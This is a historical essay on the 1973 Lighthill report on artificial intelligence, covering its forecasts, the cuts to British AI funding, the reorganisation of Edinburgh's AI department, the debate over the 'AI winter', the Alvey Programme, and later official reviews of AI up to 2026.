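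Sources disagree about when the debate took place. AIAI's *BBC TV* (2017), a page from Edinburgh's Artificial Intelligence Applications Institute, labels the recording June 1973, while Wikipedia's article on the report gives 9 May. The computer file containing McCarthy's outline is dated 22 June. If the debate was on 9 May, he would have had little reason to work on the outline six weeks later, so late June or soon afterwards seems more likely. This is not conclusive, because he might only have resaved an old file, and the June label could refer to either the recording or the broadcast.

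### The forecasts up to 2000

Lighthill refused to speculate beyond the end of the twentieth century, and he thought that nobody should base research decisions on such speculation. Later advances therefore fall outside his forecast. They can still refute his explanation, because he presented the combinatorial explosion as a general obstacle, which would apply after 2000 as much as before.

Lighthill's forecast was much better than those he quoted from scientists' letters. The scientists had suggested that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Neither happened. The fission he predicted partly happened, since by the 1990s researchers in speech, vision and robotics largely worked in separate communities. He also picked out factory assembly as promising, and industrial robots did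 spread. *What is science for?* cites a 1986 interview with him in *Machine Intelligence News*, titled "The development of AI has been very much as I forecast".

Chess is a more mixed case. In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish international master whom Lighthill thanked in his report, bet McCarthy that no program would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won. But programs reached master level in the 1980s, mainly by searching faster, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, and its builders had tuned its scoring formula with help from grandmasters. This fits Lighthill's description of computer chess as human knowledge combined with machine speed, but the weak play he found discouraging in 1972 was a poor guide to how far that combination could go. McCarthy was wrong too, since Deep Blue did not need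 the kind of pattern recognition he had expected.

Lighthill's pessimism about speech looked misplaced by the late 1990s, when people could buy dictation software with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words. Its developers had trained it on recordings and text, from which it learned how words sound and which words tend to follow one another. To avoid the combinatorial explosion, they used a method that engineers already knew in 1972. When many paths lead to the same point, and the rest of the route depends only on that point, a program can keep the best path to each point and discard the others. With ten possible points at each of ten steps, the program makes about a thousand comparisons instead of following ten billion paths.

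Machine translation developed more as Lighthill had expected. From the 1970s, a Canadian system translated weather bulletins successfully because their vocabulary and grammar were restricted. The general translators that appeared on the web in the late 1990s gave readers the gist of a page but made many mistakes.

### Which premise failed

The clearest test of Lighthill's general argument came from game programs that taught themselves. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and played millions of games against itself to learn how to score positions and which moves were worth examining. It then beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. AlphaZero had in effect created its own heuristics, the problem Sutherland had thought nobody was close to solving.

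Large language models applied learning to a much wider range of tasks. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and parts of words could continue a sentence with any of about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten such pieces. It has learned from an enormous amount of text to estimate how likely each piece is to come next, so it can produce a continuation one piece at a time without searching through all the possible sequences.

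As of 2026, general-purpose models of this kind translate, write software, hold spoken conversations and prove theorems. Lighthill called Winograd's program a robot with which its author conversed, so by his usage these models are robots too, and much more general ones. Driverless cars that use trained neural networks to interpret their surroundings carry paying passengers through city traffic, which supports McCarthy's view that driving would need AI techniques.

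Lighthill was right that exhaustive search is hopeless on large problems and that capable programs need a great deal of knowledge. But he wrongly assumed that people would have to put this knowledge into programs subject by subject. Once programs could learn from examples or from their own play, researchers could use similar training methods for many subjects. More knowledge could also make a search easier by showing which possibilities to ignore, whereas Lighthill had expected it mainly to increase the number of combinations.

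Lighthill concluded that general-purpose programs were remote, and language models are no less general for having learned from text that people wrote. A defender of Lighthill could reply that the models' intelligence still comes from those people. This objection has some merit, but AlphaZero learned without any human games.

Lighthill had some reason to underestimate learning, because the computers of 1972 were far too slow to train anything like AlphaZero or a language model. Even so, Arthur Samuel had written a draughts program in the 1950s that adjusted its own scoring formula, and Michie listed this type of learning among the field's methods in his reply. Faster computers helped much more than the arithmetic of exhaustive search suggests. A thousandfold increase in speed lets a program with ten choices at each step look only three steps further ahead, but it gives a program that learns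 from its own games a thousand times as much practice.

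## British AI funding and official reviews of AI after 1973

Lighthill did not tell the SRC how much to spend on AI or which grants to end. His report therefore gives little indication of what British researchers lost, and later writers have described the damage very differently.

### How much the SRC cut

Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI says that British AI research virtually halted. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in their widely used textbook that the government ended support for AI at all but two universities. Agar reaches a narrower conclusion in *What is science for?*, finding that the SRC continued to fund categories A and C, but separately, which left no place for category B, the basic research between them.

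Nobody seems to have published a reliable year-by-year series of SRC grants for AI, so the size of the overall cut remains uncertain. Staff numbers are a partial substitute. Williams and colleagues report that Edinburgh's Department of Artificial Intelligence had four academic staff by 1979, a tiny number for what had been one of the world's main centres. Howe also says the department's growth in the 1980s started from four. The number was low partly because Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin moved to computer science within the university in 1979, and it probably leaves out researchers on temporary grants.

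Crevier's description is too strong for Edinburgh. In the 1970s David Warren developed Edinburgh Prolog, a version of the programming language Prolog, in which people write facts and rules in logic and the computer searches for answers that follow from them. Alan Bundy and his colleagues used Prolog to write MECHO, which solved school mechanics problems stated in English. Longuet-Higgins supervised a 1977 thesis on computer vision by Geoffrey Hinton, later a leading figure in neural networks. The Edinburgh Turtle was a small motorised robot that children programmed to draw shapes. After a firm was licensed to make it in 1981, British schools bought more than 1,000.

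It is also unclear what happened to Edinburgh's request for a PDP-10. Researchers there eventually used a machine of this family, which its manufacturer had renamed the DECsystem-10. Warren and his colleagues published an account of their Prolog compiler for it in 1977. Bundy (1983) sent *Edinburgh AI Dept*, a description of the department for an online discussion group, from a DEC-10 at the regional computing centre. The SRC may have refused Michie and later relented, or somebody may have bought the machine for other users. Either way, Edinburgh got access to American software, which had been Michie's main argument for the purchase.

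### Edinburgh after the report

The Freddy robot project was the first to be cut. Michie dates its "axeing" to February 1973 and the publication of Lighthill's report to April. If he is right, the published report cannot have caused the decision, although he adds that the text had already circulated informally among government departments and agencies.

The robot, Freddy II, lasted longer. Williams and colleagues date it to 1973–1976, and the team published its main paper on assembly in 1975. The decision probably ended the large project Michie had planned, while a smaller group kept the robot running. Members of the team later developed RAPT, a language for describing an assembly task by how the objects should fit together, so the programmer did not have to specify each movement of the arm.

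Michie's account of Lighthill's visit also changed. In 1973 he asked why Lighthill had not asked to see Freddy. In 1990 he wrote that Lighthill had asked to see it, but had not wanted the team to operate or explain it.

The School of Artificial Intelligence had failed to settle the quarrels at Edinburgh, so the University Court appointed a committee under Norman Feather, which consulted people inside and outside the university. Howe says it reported in 1974, while Fleck dates the review to 1973. The committee wanted to keep AI research but not the School. In 1974 the university replaced the School with a single Department of Artificial Intelligence under Bernard Meltzer, a specialist in automated reasoning, and set up a separate Machine Intelligence Research Unit for Michie. Longuet-Higgins moved to Sussex. Michie ran his unit until 1984, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Images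 relating to the History of Artificial Intelligence*, and in 1983 he helped to found the Turing Institute in Glasgow.

Unlike its predecessors, the new department taught undergraduates. It offered its first course in 1974/75 and had a joint degree with linguistics by 1982. This addressed one of the main complaints other departments had made about the AI groups.

Michie described the departures from Edinburgh as a "mass exodus" of people whom the collapse of funding had forced abroad. Some did go abroad, including Harry Barrow, who had been central to Freddy and went to the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California. But Robert Kowalski, whose work on logic underlies Prolog, moved to Imperial College London, and Gregory had left for Bristol before the review began.

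### Why support shrank

The historian Thomas Haigh argues that the decision to cut funding came before the review. In his 2023 *Communications of the ACM* column, "There Was No 'First AI Winter'", he writes that the SRC commissioned Lighthill specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Haigh cites Agar's paper, but Agar's finding is more modest. A preliminary steer from Flowers shows that he had doubts about AI, but not that he had already decided to cut its funding.

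Michie notes, however, that the SRC's Council had endorsed the Computing Science Committee's 1972 review, which earmarked machine intelligence, the theory of computation and the structure of computers for increased support. He says nobody ever referred Lighthill's report to the Council, so this remained the SRC's official policy. Agar describes the report as having gone to the SRC, so the two accounts differ on how far it got. At least one Council member, Eric Eastwood of the General Electric Company, disagreed with Lighthill.

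The Lighthill report prevailed over an official policy even though it contained no costed recommendations. Martin Lam, a former civil servant whose 1990 assessment of Lighthill prompted Michie's article, offered an explanation based on his experience of serving on a jury and, during the same period, on a government board that allocated research money. In both, he found that well-meaning people who did not know what to think were grateful to anyone who expressed a strong view, and a collective judgement then formed around that view. Lam thought this was why the report had far more effect than its wording justified, particularly on the great majority who had never read it and knew only that it was unfavourable to AI.

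This explanation fits the evidence better than a simple order from the top. Flowers left the SRC in 1973, and support for basic AI research remained weak under his successors. The explanation also helps explain why Lighthill's approval of categories A and C did so little for the reputation of AI as a whole.

The quarrels also affected the retreat, especially its form. Edinburgh would probably have had to separate Michie from his colleagues even without Lighthill's report. Even Sutherland, the strongest defender of basic research in the 1973 volume, estimated that British work was about seven years behind American work. A funder could take this as a reason either to catch up or to leave an expensive subject to the Americans.

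In December 1973, after the oil crisis began, the government announced large spending cuts, and high inflation reduced the value of research grants for years. These pressures made it harder to restore what the SRC had cut, though they came too late to explain the end of the Freddy project in February 1973.

American researchers tried to change the SRC's mind. Nilsson and his ten co-signatories, from SRI, Stanford, MIT and the University of Southern California, wrote to Flowers on 16 May 1973. Charles Rosen, also of SRI, sent his own letter on 1 June. In December another correspondent, Rutovitz, wrote to the SRC's new chairman, Sam Edwards, suggesting a crawler that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory planned to send to Mars as a practical example of category B research. None of these letters seems to have had much effect.

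Lam doubted that the retreat had made Lighthill's pessimism self-fulfilling. He argued that too many people worked on AI in other countries for one British report to have caused its slow progress. Michie replied that this was no comfort to British researchers, since Lighthill had meant his advice to improve the health of AI in Britain. Both points are sound, because the cuts can explain why Britain had fewer people working on AI but not why programs everywhere struggled with large problems.

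### The American cuts and the "first AI winter"

Many histories treat the British cuts as part of a first "AI winter", a general period of reduced funding and interest that they date from about 1974 to 1980. In the usual account, Lighthill's report destroyed support in Britain and then encouraged American funders to ask harder questions.

American AI was very vulnerable to a change of attitude at one agency, the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which funded research for the military. ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world put together, and most of the money went to MIT and Stanford. It gave grants to well-connected groups without formal competition or a commitment to produce anything in particular.

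There was such a change, but it had American causes. Haigh points to a law by which Congress, worried during the Vietnam War about military influence over universities, barred ARPA from funding research without a direct military purpose. He dates the law to 1973, but Congress first imposed a restriction of this kind on military research in 1969, and ARPA added "Defense" to its name, becoming DARPA, in 1972. The pressure on American laboratories therefore began before the Lighthill Report appeared. George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, then pressed the AI laboratories to show how their work would help the armed forces.

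The timing shows only that the collapse abroad could have happened without Lighthill's report. The report may still have given American sceptics a convenient authority to quote. Haigh leaves open whether, and how, an attack on one British laboratory caused a collapse in another country.

Haigh also doubts that there was a general collapse. He looked at the membership of SIGART, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members when the report came out in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978, after what were supposedly the worst five years. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, so its growth doesn't fully explain SIGART's. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books during the 1970s, according to Google's database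 of printed English.

These figures are good evidence against a general loss of interest, but weaker evidence about funding. Joining a society costs far less than running a robotics laboratory, and a student who could not get a research post could still be a member. Haigh accepts that the few famous laboratories may have suffered. He suggests that their experience was taken as the history of the whole field because their members wrote most of the memoirs and gave most of the speeches.

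The figures also don't show that British AI did well, since they come from a largely American society. Britain did retreat from one kind of research, concentrated at one university, during a decade when AI was growing internationally. This arguably reflects worse on the British decision than the usual account, in which everyone else was retreating too.

### The 1982 review and the Alvey Programme

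The British government restored AI funding largely because of competition from abroad. In the early 1980s Japan launched its Fifth Generation project to build computers for AI, and the government feared that Britain's computer industry would fall behind. Howe notes that Warren's Edinburgh Prolog, developed during Edinburgh's leanest years, had strongly influenced the Japanese project.

By then the SRC had become the Science and Engineering Research Council (SERC), which held a meeting in September 1982 on "intelligent knowledge-based systems", programs that apply a store of expert knowledge to a problem. The meeting's findings later became part of the government's plans, according to an introduction to the web edition of the volume by Lighthill and colleagues. In October, Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer completed a review of British AI research. They thought Lighthill's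 report had been right for its day, but now recommended expansion, including a "significant upgrading" of staff and facilities at Edinburgh.

Needham and Swinnerton-Dyer were poorly placed to judge the earlier report impartially. Lighthill had thanked both men for their help in 1972, and Needham had sat on Flowers's group and written a reply that supported the main conclusions. Their verdict still has some value because they knew the field and were willing to recommend a change of course, but nobody from the side that lost in 1973 contributed to it.

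SERC's chairman, John Kingman, wrote to Lighthill about the review. In his reply that November, Lighthill claimed that the changes following his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish". He blamed difficulties in the old department for the departures of Gregory and Longuet-Higgins, and said that Michie had since "moved to the sidelines". He named the university's principal, John Burnett, and a former principal, Michael Swann, as witnesses. Lighthill had thanked Swann, among others, in 1972, so the university's leadership may have contributed to the diagnosis it later confirmed.

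Lighthill had a point about the organisation, because the single department lasted until 1998 and the School had lasted only about three years. But the department was hardly flourishing, since it had four academic staff and the reviewers called for a significant upgrading.

Lighthill approved of the Alvey Programme, which the government launched in 1983. Its planned budget was £350 million over five years, with about £200 million from the government and the rest from industry. Companies and universities would carry out most projects together. The budget covered microchips, software engineering and the design of interfaces between people and computers, as well as AI.

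Even so, the effect on AI was large. Howe reports that Edinburgh's department grew from four to fifteen academic staff. Lam quotes an official reviewer's estimate that the programme added 150 or 200 professional staff to academic AI research in Britain. At Edinburgh, Alvey funded a major project on recognising continuous speech in real time, a goal that Lighthill had thought a waste of money. Robotics also returned, in collaborative projects on automated assembly, unmanned vehicles and machine vision.

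Michie thought that officials were still prejudiced against AI despite the new funding. He wrote that they spoke of "knowledge-based systems" instead of "artificial intelligence" because Lighthill had discredited the bridge between computing and psychology. Planning and logic programming could fit under the new name, but machine learning could not easily be included. Michie had a stake in this, since he championed programs that learned rules from examples of experts' decisions. If he was right that machine learning was left out, this was unfortunate, because later programs used learning to overcome the limits that Lighthill had described.

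Lam had the opposite worry, that Alvey had so far produced researchers and techniques more than useful products, and he asked whether AI was still promising "jam tomorrow". The programme did not save the industry it was meant to strengthen, and in 1990 the Japanese company Fujitsu bought 80 per cent of ICL, Britain's largest computer manufacturer. In a later column in Communications of the ACM, Haigh dates the real AI winter to this period, when a government-funded bubble in expert systems burst and a two-decade slump followed.

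### Later official assessments

Michie thought the Lighthill report showed what was wrong with the British habit of asking an expert in some other field to write such reviews. He preferred the American committee that had reviewed machine translation in 1966 under John Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories who knew the technology. Researchers could at least trust that such a committee had taken the question seriously, although American money for translation dried up after its report. Michie also admitted that thorough inquiries could go wrong. In 1912 a British defence committee sifted documents, cross-examined experts and recommended giving up aeroplanes for balloons, a mistake that its chairman, Lord Esher, had to correct the following year.

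In April 2018 a House of Lords committee published a report on AI, following a procedure that differed from Lighthill's in almost every part. A group of peers took evidence from researchers, companies and officials, and published it. Committee members who disagree can force a vote, which the minutes record. The government has to respond to the report, but the committee controls no research budget. The peers concluded that Britain was in a strong position to lead in developing and using AI and in its ethics. Georghiou (2018) explains in *To every thing there is a season* that they looked to the Alvey programme for lessons from the past. Luke Georghiou had helped to write the programme's official evaluation.

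The UK AI Security Institute, which the government founded as the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed in 2025, relies less on testimony. Its technical staff test AI models, sometimes before release. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which drew on two years of these tests, models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. Lighthill had no comparable measurements, and he declined a demonstration of Freddy, if Michie's later account is correct. The institute depends on companies for early access to their models and belongs to a government department, so its reports give an institutional view without separate replies from critics. It funds some outside research on AI safety but does not set the research councils' spending on AI.

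The *International AI Safety Report* is closer to Lighthill's report because it reviews published research and does not run its own tests. But more than a hundred experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026 and led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An advisory panel, with members nominated by more than thirty countries and international organisations, commented on it, but the writers had the final say over the text. The report describes the questions on which experts disagree and makes no policy recommendations. No research grants depend directly on its conclusions.
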